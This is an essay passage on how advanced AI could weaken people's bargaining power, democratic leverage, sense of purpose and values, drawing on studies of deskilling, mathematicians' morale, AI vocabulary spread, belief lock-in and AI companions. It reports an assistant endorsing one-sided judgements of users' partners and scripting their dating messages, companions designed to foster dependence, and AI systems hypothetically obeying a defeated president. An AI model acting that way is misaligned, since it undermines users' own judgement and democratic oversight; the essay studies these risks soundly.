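Together, these figures are weak evidence for the argument. Workers' share of income is falling, as it would if the argument were right, but it was already falling for other reasons, and there is little sign yet that AI has made people unnecessary.

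### Could people own capital instead?

If income moves from labour to capital, people could protect themselves by owning capital. In the earlier example, workers who owned half the capital would receive 20% of national income as pay and another 40% as owners, which would restore their original 60%. If the labour share fell to zero, they would need to own 60% of the capital.

Most people own far less than that. EconoTimes reported that in the Federal Reserve's latest survey, the wealthiest tenth of American households held nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the bottom half about 2%. Barr used different Federal Reserve data in July, which put the top tenth's share at 59% and the bottom half's at less than 3%. If all income came from capital and followed the survey's distribution of wealth, the bottom half would receive about 2% of it before taxes or benefits.

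Boix discusses a way to spread ownership that the political writer Thomas Paine suggested in the 1790s. The state would give every child some capital at birth. As adults, they could spend the returns but not the capital, so nobody could squander it. Boix suggests that a tax on robots could pay for this, and would introduce it only if AI created a permanently unemployed class.

That may be too late if the people without work have lost political influence by then. Spreading ownership while employers and governments still need people would be safer, but it would mean taxing owners for a problem that might never arise.

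Owning capital also gives people less bargaining power than doing necessary work. A strike stops production, but when small shareholders sell in protest, somebody else buys the shares and the company carries on. Small shareholders can also vote on how a company is run, but they rarely decide the outcome.

Ownership also lasts only as long as the state protects it. In 1876, the Japanese government converted the samurai's hereditary payments into bonds, and inflation soon reduced the bonds' value. The samurai now owned capital, but they no longer had the power to protect what it was worth.

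Even so, capital is probably safer than welfare payments. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people who live on state payments come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. A government can cut benefits for the poor without affecting the rich, but it can't confiscate small shareholdings as easily, because the laws that protect them also protect the holdings of rich and powerful people.

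### Votes without wages

People do not need a job to vote. Pensioners cannot strike, and many pay little income tax, but politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. If most people lost their wages to AI, they would be an even larger group of voters, with a strong shared interest in taxing AI profits.

Boix thinks elections could preserve democracy. Politicians would lose if they ignored the harm, so they would retrain workers, share out the profits or even block some uses of AI. The economy would change, but voters would still have good reason to support democracy.

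This objection is serious and may well hold for a long time. But pensioners have allies who still work. Their children would have to support them if pensions fell, and most workers expect to draw a pension one day. A population in which hardly anyone worked would have few such allies.

Elections also depend on people to carry out the result. Presidents who lose usually leave office, partly because soldiers and officials would not obey an order to ignore the result. If AI systems did most of the work of soldiers and officials and obeyed the president, a president who lost would have a much better chance of staying in power. Preventing this would require laws and technical controls that stop any one person from commanding the systems, and the time to introduce them is while people still do most of this work.

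Money can weaken votes without anyone breaking the law. According to Boix, the richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of campaign contributions in federal elections until the early 1990s, but 40% in 2012. They gave about as much as trade unions in the 1980s, and four times as much as unions by 2012. If AI made its owners much richer, they could spend more to keep their taxes low and their rivals out of the market.

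### Are established democracies sturdier?

History gives some support to the idea that rich democracies last. Boix counts 69 times that a democracy became a dictatorship between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries where the average income was below $2,500 a year (in 1996 dollars), and another third where it was between $2,500 and $5,000. None happened where it was above $10,000.

The implications for AI depend on why rich democracies survived. One possible reason is that extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, so the rich do not object to taxes strongly enough to overthrow a government. If so, growth from AI would make democracy safer. Another possible reason is that rich countries needed educated workers, whom it was costly to repress, in which case AI would make democracy less safe.

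For most of history these two reasons have gone together, because countries usually became rich through their people's work. Several oil states, however, became rich without needing most of their citizens' work, and few of them became democracies. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one. This suggests that wealth that does not depend on citizens' work does little to create democracy, but does not necessarily destroy an existing one.

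But Norway is only a partial test, because most of its government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and it still needs teachers, soldiers and taxpayers. No democracy has yet been able to manage without most of its people. An established democracy has a better chance than a new one of remaining democratic in that situation, but nobody knows how good that chance is.

Boix is less hopeful about poorer countries. Many of them have grown by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers. If robots made that labour unnecessary, companies could move their factories back to the rich countries where they sell most of their goods. Poorer countries would lose jobs and tax revenue, which could weaken new democracies and make dictatorships less likely to liberalise. Elections in the rich countries would do little to correct this, because workers who lose their jobs in countries like Bangladesh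 cannot vote in them.

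## Purpose: work, skill and reasons for effort

Even people who kept their incomes and their votes might find that less and less depended on what they did. Purpose here means having aims that one's own effort makes a difference to. A retired claims handler who coaches a football team has purpose without a job or pay. A clerk who approves an AI system's decisions all day has a job and pay, but little purpose if the results would be the same without the clerk. Purpose is also distinct from happiness, since the parents of a newborn may be exhausted and miserable and still have no doubt that their efforts matter.

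AI threatens some aims more than others. If a claims handler wants widows to get their money quickly, an AI system that pays them sooner achieves that aim without the handler's work. But a helicopter is no use to someone who wants to climb a mountain, because the aim is to do the climbing. Much of the disagreement about AI and purpose is over whether aims like the climber's are enough for a good life.

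### Life after necessary work

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years, people in the richer countries would be four to eight times better off. They would have more or less solved the "economic problem" of meeting their needs, and might work fifteen hours a week, mostly out of habit. Keynes viewed this prospect with some dread, because people had spent their whole history learning to strive. He found the outlook "very depressing" when he considered how the wealthy, who had already escaped the economic problem, were living. He still hoped that people would eventually learn to use their freedom well.

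Incomes in Britain and the United States have grown roughly as much as Keynes expected, yet most full-time employees still work well over thirty hours a week. Most people never got the free time, so his worry has not been tested in any rich society.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that paid work is bad for most people and that machines should take it over. But he warns that machines could also cut the link between what people do and what happens in the world. If AI makes the medical discoveries and solves the political problems, people will enjoy results they did nothing to bring about. Danaher considers merging people with machines so that people stay useful, but he prefers a life built around games. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the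 hole but chooses to use a club, which takes skill, and the golfer is no less skilled if a robot can do it better.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines technology so advanced that machines do everything better than people, and asks which purposes would be left. Paid work would go first, followed by much of what people expect to do with their free time. People would have one less reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, and one less reason to shop if an AI system knew their tastes better than they did. Machines might even take over some of the work of raising children. But people could still set themselves goals that they have to reach without help. They could also give each other reasons for effort. For example, a friend might want you to sing at her wedding, even if someone else would sing better, or you might have promised to visit a grave, which a robot can't do for you.

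Danaher and Bostrom make a good case that AI could not abolish every purpose. Philosophers can't determine by argument whether most people would take up the purposes that remained, because that depends on psychology and custom.

### Unemployment in Marienthal

The best-known evidence about people who lose their work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed at the start of the Depression. About three-quarters of its 478 families had nobody in work. A team led by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel collected household budgets, library records and diaries of how people spent their days, and timed people walking down the main street. The three published their study in 1933.

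Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the villagers had far more time to read and the library had stopped charging. Men walked slowly, kept stopping, and often could not say what they had done all day. Women walked faster because they still had households to run. The researchers concluded that the women had lost their wages but still had work to do. This fits the distinction between employment and purpose, since both men and women had lost jobs at the mill, but the women still had people depending on what they did.

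But the families had also lost most of their money. The researchers sorted them by attitude and compared their monthly incomes, adjusted for family size. Families they called "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings per adult, those they called "resigned" had 30, those in despair had 25 and the apathetic had 19. Morale followed income closely, so we cannot tell from the study how the villagers would have lived on full pay. They were also poor during a depression, and could lose their benefits for doing casual work. The mill also closed suddenly, whereas if AI removed work gradually, many of those affected would be young people who had never had a job.

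### Why people might stop learning

People may stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. Suppose training as a specialist costs a student £60,000 in fees and lost wages, then raises their pay by £10,000 a year. If the skill stays in demand for twenty years, the student earns an extra £200,000 and the training is well worth it. If the student expects AI to take over after four years, they would expect to earn only £40,000 extra, and it makes sense to do something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It depends on what people expect AI to do, so it can happen even if those expectations are wrong.

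Predictions that AI will replace workers have been wrong before. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would become obsolete. Employment in radiology has grown since then, as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, pointed out in the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). If medical students had believed Hinton, hospitals would now be short of radiologists. Narayanan warns that students today who expect AI to replace everyone may rush to make money and neglect to learn. If AI turns out to make skilled people more productive, those students will have wasted their best years for learning.

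Carvalho describes an extreme version called "human productivity collapse", in which people who have to compete with AI put less effort into learning, and those who come after them have fewer successful people to copy. Forecasters usually compare AI with a fixed standard of human ability. In this scenario the standard falls, so AI could overtake people partly because their abilities were declining. The collapse is part of a broader tail risk, for which Carvalho sees the closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies. That precedent is hard to apply to AI because those societies also suffered conquest, epidemics and the loss of their land.

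A shortage of skilled people would push up their pay, which should draw students back. In the example, training would be worthwhile even for a four-year career if it raised pay by more than £15,000 a year. But students also need teachers, and the insurance office would have none if it lost all its experienced staff. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars once satellites made it seem unnecessary, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly for fear that an enemy could disrupt the satellites. Restarting was fairly easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it.

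Individuals can lose skills in a similar way. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which people are most tempted to use AI for tasks they have not yet mastered, and then lose what little skill they had. He recommends mastering a task before using AI for it. That is good advice for a professor who controls his own time, but the insurance office in the earlier example would have to pay trainees to do slowly what its AI system does immediately.

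### Do doctors lose their skill?

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through disuse after a machine takes over the task. The study most often cited as evidence of it in medicine is about colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen, and the centres used it only on some days.

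| | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients than before. Even with AI on, they did no better than they had on their own a few months earlier.

All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average. They are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was also searching. If that explanation is right, the doctors lost a reason to try hard, which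 is closer to purpose than to skill.

Other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, almost twice as many as in the first. The doctors may have hurried because they were busier. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no figures for how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how much they find. The patients in the two periods also differed, and adjusting for age and sex may not have fully corrected for this. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

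In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial that found no lasting harm. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
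|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once AI is removed. In that case, the loss would be easy to reverse.

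The Norwegian results have their own weaknesses. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the roughly two-year trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no benefit from AI, so they may never have relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and treats that finding as an early signal.

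The argument about hardening depends more on what happens to doctors who never learn to work without AI. Neither study can show this, because even the least experienced of the Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

### The young mathematicians

Mathematics may be the first profession in which AI has taken over a task that many people entered it to do. Chu (2026) reported in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* that by autumn 2026, AI agents needed only hours to solve problems that had occupied mathematicians for decades. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, asked young mathematicians how they felt about this. They received anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions.

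*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that about 70% of respondents had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% had become more likely. AI's progress had made 77% less motivated to do research and 10% more motivated. They answered before November, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. A computer has checked every line, but mathematicians are still working out why it works.

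Some of the answers describe the loss of teachers and role models that Carvalho fears. Supervisors often told students who brought them a difficulty to ask the AI, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Other respondents said professors had sent them AI proofs to check. Some had stopped discussing unfinished work, because a colleague with a good AI model might finish it first. One visitor agreed with a research group to work on its problem without AI, but emailed the group a complete AI proof a few days later.

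The survey has serious limits. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) notes that participation was voluntary and that the researchers do not consider the sample representative. Worried students probably had more reason to reply. The question about careers recorded only the direction of change, so a student whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counted the same as one whose chance fell to 10%. Many would have left anyway. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports that, across the sciences in general, 53% leave academia at the end of their PhD. Although 81% of respondents had thought about changing their plans because of AI, few had decided to.

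Lost purpose is also hard to separate from fear of unemployment. About three-quarters of respondents expected AI to make a permanent academic job harder to get. One compared paying a postdoctoral researcher $40,000 a year with buying a professor $2,000 worth of AI.

Asked why they had chosen mathematics, the survey's respondents most often mentioned understanding a subject deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. People can still understand a proof that AI has found, but more than half of respondents said they would leave if research came down to digesting AI's proofs. One compared such a proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks: every plank is sound, but someone who has never climbed through the valley will not understand why the bridge has to be there. For these mathematicians, understanding seems to come from the search, so a finished proof gives them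 less of it than an outsider might expect.

Older mathematicians tend to be more hopeful. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that the profession should care less about who proved what first and more about understanding, judgement and communication. At the MIT discussion that Chu reported, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that mathematics needs human understanding to be important. Some survey respondents replied that this is easy to say when you have a permanent job. They doubted that anyone would pay large numbers of young people to explain machines' proofs, and expected AI to learn to explain them too.

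### Chess and the leisured classes

Optimists usually cite chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess programs have since become far stronger than any human. The game has still flourished, and Chess.com, the largest website for playing it, passed 100 million members in 2022. People also still run races, although cars are faster, and knit jumpers they could buy for less than the cost of the wool.

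People may even get better at a skill after machines overtake them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. The players made better decisions after AI beat the best humans in 2016, and more of their moves were new. This is the reverse of Carvalho's collapse. Go players still had reason to improve because they compete with each other, and AI gave them a very good way to learn.

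Not every player felt that way. Lee Sedol, one of the champions AI had beaten, retired in 2019 and called AI "an entity that cannot be defeated". Still, chess and Go are convincing evidence that people can care deeply about doing something a machine does better.

Both games protect human effort with a rule that players can train with a program but must not consult one during a game. Spectators also want to watch people. Mathematicians could also hold contests without AI, and some would enjoy them, but they could not turn a theorem that AI had already proved back into an open problem.

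People of leisure are a less convincing example. Charles Darwin never needed a salary and worked hard all his life, but his work produced new knowledge. Landowners sat in parliament, and many pensioners look after grandchildren whose parents need the help. Such people have purpose without paid employment, but often because somebody needs what they do. People of leisure who spend their time on golf and cards are closer to the life Danaher recommends, and Keynes was thinking of people like them when he called the outlook depressing. His view is also weak evidence, because it was one man's impression of his own class.

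### When other people need the work

A chess player who refuses a computer's help risks only losing the game, but a doctor who refuses it might miss a cancer. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. A patient who believed those figures would want the doctor to use AI, even if the doctor enjoyed searching without it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that part of the gap arose because using AI had made doctors worse at working without it. A trial at Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference, and the hospital stopped using the system. A good doctor's effort therefore still matters a great deal for now. If AI became clearly better, doctors who refused it to preserve their sense of purpose would leave patients worse off.

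So the chess example does not apply to most work that people do for its results, but it applies better to work in which human effort is part of what others want. A pupil may try harder with an essay if a teacher is going to read it, and someone who writes to a ministry about a dying parent may want a person to read the letter. Nobody knows how much work of this kind there would be, and the amount would shrink if people cared less whether a human was involved.

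Narayanan expects a different kind of useful work to survive. When ships got engines, they no longer needed rowers, but the crew still had to decide where to go and keep the ship under control. Similarly, people would do less building and more judging and directing. AI is still much better at tasks whose answers are easy to check, so this may describe the next decade or two quite well. Whether there will be enough of this work is less certain. An ancient Greek trireme had 170 rowers, and a modern container ship may have a crew of about 20, although the world now has many more ships. If AI also became better than people at judging and directing, people would keep that work only by insisting on it, as Narayanan thinks they should.

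Hobbies also do little to preserve skills that people no longer use at work. Chess clubs will keep producing good players because people enjoy chess, but hardly anyone will settle difficult insurance claims for fun. If a town wants people who can still do this in thirty years, someone will have to pay people to keep practising.

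## Identity and values: when the standard of judgement changes too

A town will pay people to keep practising a skill only if it still cares whether people have it. AI could also change what people care about, what they believe, what they admire and who they take themselves to be. When a baseline shifts, people forget how things used to be but might mind if they remembered, whereas people whose values have changed could remember perfectly well and not mind.

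### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues think of culture as a population of ideas, habits and stories that compete to be copied. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and money do. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses, as parasites exploit their hosts. Until now, all of them have needed people to carry them, which has limited how much harm they could do. The Shakers, for example, an American Christian sect, banned sex and so depended on converts. They had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

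AI could remove this limit. AI systems can already write songs and arguments, pass them to each other and select what people see. An idea might then spread because AI systems can easily process and repeat it, even if it doesn't benefit people. It could also spread faster than people learn to resist it. People took years to become wary of spam and social media algorithms, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to produce subtler versions of both.

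Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out a similar character in models from other companies. The case shows that AI can reproduce a piece of culture. But people spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so the case is much weaker evidence of what AI would select without people.

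The old limit on harmful customs was also fairly loose. Foot-binding crippled Chinese women for centuries, because a harmful custom can last as long as enough people survive to continue it. AI systems also still need people to build them and pay for their electricity. An idea that ruined its human supporters today would soon lose its AI systems too, so the argument applies fully only to a far more automated economy.

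*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and rejects the view that AI is an independent participant in culture. Such technologies can make a culture more uniform or more varied. Societies have tempered their effects with institutions such as editors, peer review and libel law, which the paper notes appeared only because people worked hard to create them. This historical point still stands, but the paper's claim that models were very far from forming new ideas as people do is harder to maintain now that AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

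### Words people didn't notice picking up

The best evidence that people unintentionally absorb things from AI concerns vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" unusually often. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether these words had entered everyday speech. They have since extended the study to April 2026. They analysed 824,634 podcast episodes and left out scripted ones, since ChatGPT might have written the scripts. To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, they combined other words that ChatGPT did not overuse and that had followed the same trend before its release.

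Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, the share of science and technology podcast episodes containing "delve" was about 44% above this estimate. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the rise was clear for only 13. Then "delve" became notorious as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models used it less, and podcasters' use of it fell to 15% below the estimate. "Boast" and "meticulous" stayed more common, perhaps because fewer people had noticed them.

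Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Afterwards, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

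People pick up words from each other to a similar extent, but hundreds of millions of people now talk to the same few systems, so one system's quirk can reach all of them. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't commit anyone to anything, and the study did not measure values. But it shows that AI can influence people without their noticing, and the decline in the use of "delve" suggests that they may resist once they notice.

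### When people and AI learn from each other

People and AI systems can also influence each other in a loop. Developers train AI systems on what people write, people adopt some of what the systems tell them, and developers train the next systems on what people then write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when such a loop would leave a whole group convinced of something false.

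In the model, users try to estimate some quantity, such as the temperature of a lake. Each takes slightly inaccurate measurements and also consults an AI system whose only information comes from users. The users treat its answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their earlier views.

Suppose an AI has 100 users, and the AI and each user give each other's confidence a weight of 0.2. If the AI starts with one unit of confidence, each user gains 0.2 units, and the AI then gets back 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 units. The old evidence now counts four times as much, although nobody has learned anything, and after another round it counts sixteen times as much. New measurements add too little each round to offset it. The group becomes certain of an answer that was largely determined by its earliest errors.

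With weights of 0.05, only 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 units come back, so the echo fades and the group finds the right temperature. The threshold is a return of 1, which 100 users reach with weights of 0.1.

Real AI systems have other sources of knowledge, and real users check facts and talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues leave open how well this would break the loop. These influences would probably help more with facts than with values, because people can't settle a disagreement about loyalty by measuring something.

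The researchers also simulated 100 people discussing four contentious topics, such as whether a shrinking population is good for future generations. Opinions ended up near one extreme on every topic. But a small language model played all 100 people, with instructions on how much to trust the AI authority, so the result is poor evidence about real people.

The real evidence comes from about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models over a year, with a focus on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times that a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two.

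Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. What people type into a chatbot can also differ from what they believe. For example, if a priest starts using ChatGPT to write sermons, the data will contain a lot more religious text even though no one's beliefs have changed.

### Handing over judgement

Conversations where people ask AI for advice give a closer view of their values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the team used Claude to rate the conversations. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They could rarely see what users did next, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms.

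Severe potential for false beliefs was more common than severe potential for the other two harms, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In others, it wrote whole conversations for users to have with someone they were dating, and the users apparently sent its messages word for word. Some users later came back and expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

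These ratings are approximate. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up when the conversation had moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own, but in those cases users had often expressed regret.

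In the main set of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no user who had clearly adopted a value judgement that was not their own. This is weak evidence that none did, because the researchers could detect such a change only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. A woman who has adopted Claude's view of her marriage may think of it as her own and so see no reason to complain.

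### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The strongest experiment on them so far is probably the one in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal workings of an open model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and each participant talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

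At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and wanted future AI companionship about 6 points more, even though their emotional and social health was no better.

The warmer versions also moved users 14 points towards seeing the AI as a friend instead of a tool, and 5 points towards believing that AI systems really are conscious, although most still thought they are not. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no clear effect on beliefs about consciousness. The experiment shows that a developer who makes a product friendlier may also, perhaps unintentionally, shift its users' views on which beings have feelings.

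Four weeks is a short time, though. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up heavier use spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. But the estimated effects were tiny (about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations), and lonely people may simply use companions more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes two other studies with conflicting results. Companions relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did in one, but daily texting with a human peer worked better in the other.

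There is good evidence that AI can change the words people use, some of their beliefs and their desire for more AI. The evidence that it changes deeper values is much weaker, partly because few studies have tried to measure this and none has followed people for long enough.

### How technology changes morality

Earlier technologies changed people's moral views. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) examines how technology changes what people think is right, leaving aside what is truly right. One way is by giving people new options, which can create new duties. Nobody had to explain why they could not be reached while out when telephones were fixed to the wall, but now that most people carry a phone, someone who chooses to be unreachable may have to justify it.

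Technology can also change the concepts people use to make moral judgements. Ventilators could keep a body functioning after the brain had stopped working, which made more organ transplants possible but left doctors unsure whether the donor was dead. The new concept of "brain death" resolved this uncertainty for most of them. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that such concepts help determine a technology's moral effects. If children grow up using the word "friend" for both people and AI systems, their idea of what friends owe each other may change.

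The philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra's best-known example is the contraceptive pill. Once couples could have sex with little risk of pregnancy, one of the main reasons for disapproving of sex before marriage weakened. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, uses the same example to separate the question of why people's values changed from the question of whether they changed for the better, which a good explanation of the change does not settle.

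Van de Poel also describes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's view that people form their values mostly before adulthood and change them little afterwards. Other research suggests that crises, migration and technology can change adults' values too. But if Inglehart is broadly right, a society's values can change completely without anybody changing their mind, as people with the old values die and people with new ones grow up. The AI systems that children use would then have the most effect on a society's values.

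### Whose values should judge the outcome?

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. This is an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. The fox may be content, but that does not show he has lost nothing. If people with little influence over their government say they never wanted any, they might have adapted their preferences in the same way.

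Some changes of taste come from learning rather than sour grapes. Elster suggested a way to tell the difference. Suppose a woman who prefers the countryside moves to a city and comes to prefer it. If she moves back and soon prefers the countryside again, her preference is following her surroundings. If she still prefers the city after living in both places, she has probably learned something about what suits her.

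L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences are hard to decide about beforehand because people cannot properly imagine them in advance and the experiences also change what they care about. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman who values her freedom may expect to hate being a parent, then have a baby and find that she cares much less about her freedom. She cannot decide whether to have a child just by asking what she wants, because the answer depends on whether she asks before or after.

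We have reason to doubt both people who approve of a change they have already adapted to (Elster) and people who condemn it without having lived through it (Paul). Parents can at least remember life without children, but when values change between generations, possibly nobody has lived as an adult under both the old values and the new ones.

### Nadia and her grandmother

Suppose a girl named Nadia, born in 2035, gets an AI companion when she is four. It remembers everything she tells it, never loses its temper and helps her through her parents' divorce. At 25 she has a job she likes and two human friends, whom she sees every few months. She talks to her companion for three hours a day. Most people her age live much the same way.

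Her grandmother thinks Nadia has missed one of the best things in life. To her, friendship means being needed by someone who can also let you down. She is proud that she once drove through the night to collect a friend from a police station, and Nadia's companion will never need that kind of help. Her grandmother also suspects that Nadia gives up on people quickly because she has never had to put up with anyone.

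Nadia thinks her grandmother is romanticising a bad system. Her grandmother's generation had plenty of lonely people, and many others spent years with friends who bored or bullied them. Nadia finds it selfish to unload her troubles on a tired human being when she doesn't have to. She enjoys her two friends because she wants nothing from them except their company.

Some young adults already sound like Nadia. Participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with AI, said their companions understood and supported them, and some preferred these relationships to human ones. One man liked companions that just listened, unlike a former therapist who kept giving him advice. Another participant felt helped but could not tell whether the companion had given "the right answer or just the answer I wanted to hear".

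Some of the disagreement between Nadia and her grandmother is about facts. Researchers could find out whether people like Nadia are lonelier, how they cope when a company shuts their companion down, and whether they give up on other people sooner. But the two women might agree on the answers and still disagree about which life is better. Suppose each woman scores both ways of life out of ten.

| | Grandmother's score | Nadia's score |
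|---|---|---|
| Life with close human friends | 7 | 5 |
| Life with an AI companion | 4 | 8 |

A survey that asks each generation about its own life would record a rise from 7 to 8. By the grandmother's values, life has fallen from 7 to 4. By Nadia's, it has improved from 5 to 8, far more than the survey suggests. Because the survey mixes these two standards, it can't be used to decide who is right. A government that relied on such surveys and the company that sells the companions would both see steady progress.

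If the company designed the companion to make Nadia want to keep using it, her approval is partly a result of that design. She may still be right, but her approval is weaker evidence than it would be if nobody had profited from it.

### Haven't changes in values usually been good?

An obvious objection is that older people have always complained about the young, as the grandmother does. In 1750, most people in Britain accepted slavery and thought that women should not vote. Many would have been horrified by their descendants' views on both, and their descendants are right. If people in 1750 had been able to stop their values from changing, the result would have been terrible.

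This is a strong objection to treating today's values as the correct standard, but a much weaker reason to expect the next change to be good. We judge past changes by the values they produced, so any change in values that people fully accept will look like progress afterwards. Suppose a society has a yes-or-no view on each of ten moral questions, and over two centuries it decides each one again by tossing a coin. On average, its people end up disagreeing with their ancestors about five of them. They believe their own answers, so they count five corrections and no mistakes, although the process was random.

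Calling the abolition of slavery progress requires better grounds than our own approval, and we have them. Enslaved people had objected all along, and some, such as Olaudah Equiano, published accounts of their experiences. Campaigners appealed to principles that many slave owners already claimed to hold, such as the Christian duty to treat others as you would want to be treated. People who changed their minds could explain why, and learning how their views had changed gave them no reason to change back.

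### Telling progress from drift

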